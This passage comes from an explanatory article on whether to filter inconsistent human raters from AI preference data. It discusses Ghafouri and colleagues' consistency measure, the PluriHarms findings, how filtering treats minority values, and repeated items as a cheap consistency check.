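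The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random prompts. Suppose one rater gives three privacy prompts 90, 90 and 90, while another gives them 20, 50 and 90 because the first two are milder. If their ratings vary equally across random prompts, the second rater counts as less consistent but may have judged more carefully. This flaw could partly explain why "inconsistent" raters gave lower harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, so they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

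### Errors or different values?

Filtering out labels is easier to justify when they are accidents or guesses than when they reflect differences in what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, points out that people may want caution where safety is critical but not in casual conversation. In such cases no single preference is correct, and removing the minority's labels makes the majority's preference look like the correct answer.

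The PluriHarms results show how this could happen even with a filter that ignores raters' opinions. The less consistent half of the raters was also more permissive, so dropping them would make the model stricter. That would remove an error if those raters were guessing, but if they found the prompts hard because they could see both sides, it would remove a view that the developer should have counted. Demographics and politics explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter would not mainly exclude one of the groups the researchers measured, but it would still favour the stricter side of the argument about harm.

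Ghafouri and colleagues accept that wavering can be informative. Someone who chooses answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn from that. They object to treating such a person like someone who has no view, or whose choice depends on the order of the answers.

Keeping raters who give the same answer when asked again is fairer to minority views than keeping only those who agree with the majority. Suppose six raters always call a prompt harmful and four always call it harmless. Filtering by agreement with the majority removes the four and leaves a unanimous verdict, while filtering by consistency keeps all ten and preserves the 60–40 split.

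Repeating some items is a cheap way to test whether raters answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, with enough other items in between that raters don't remember their earlier answers. This would catch people who answer at random, but not those who interpret the question differently. For example, one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Both would pass, and the developer would have to ask them how they understood the word to learn whether the instructions were unclear or their values differed.
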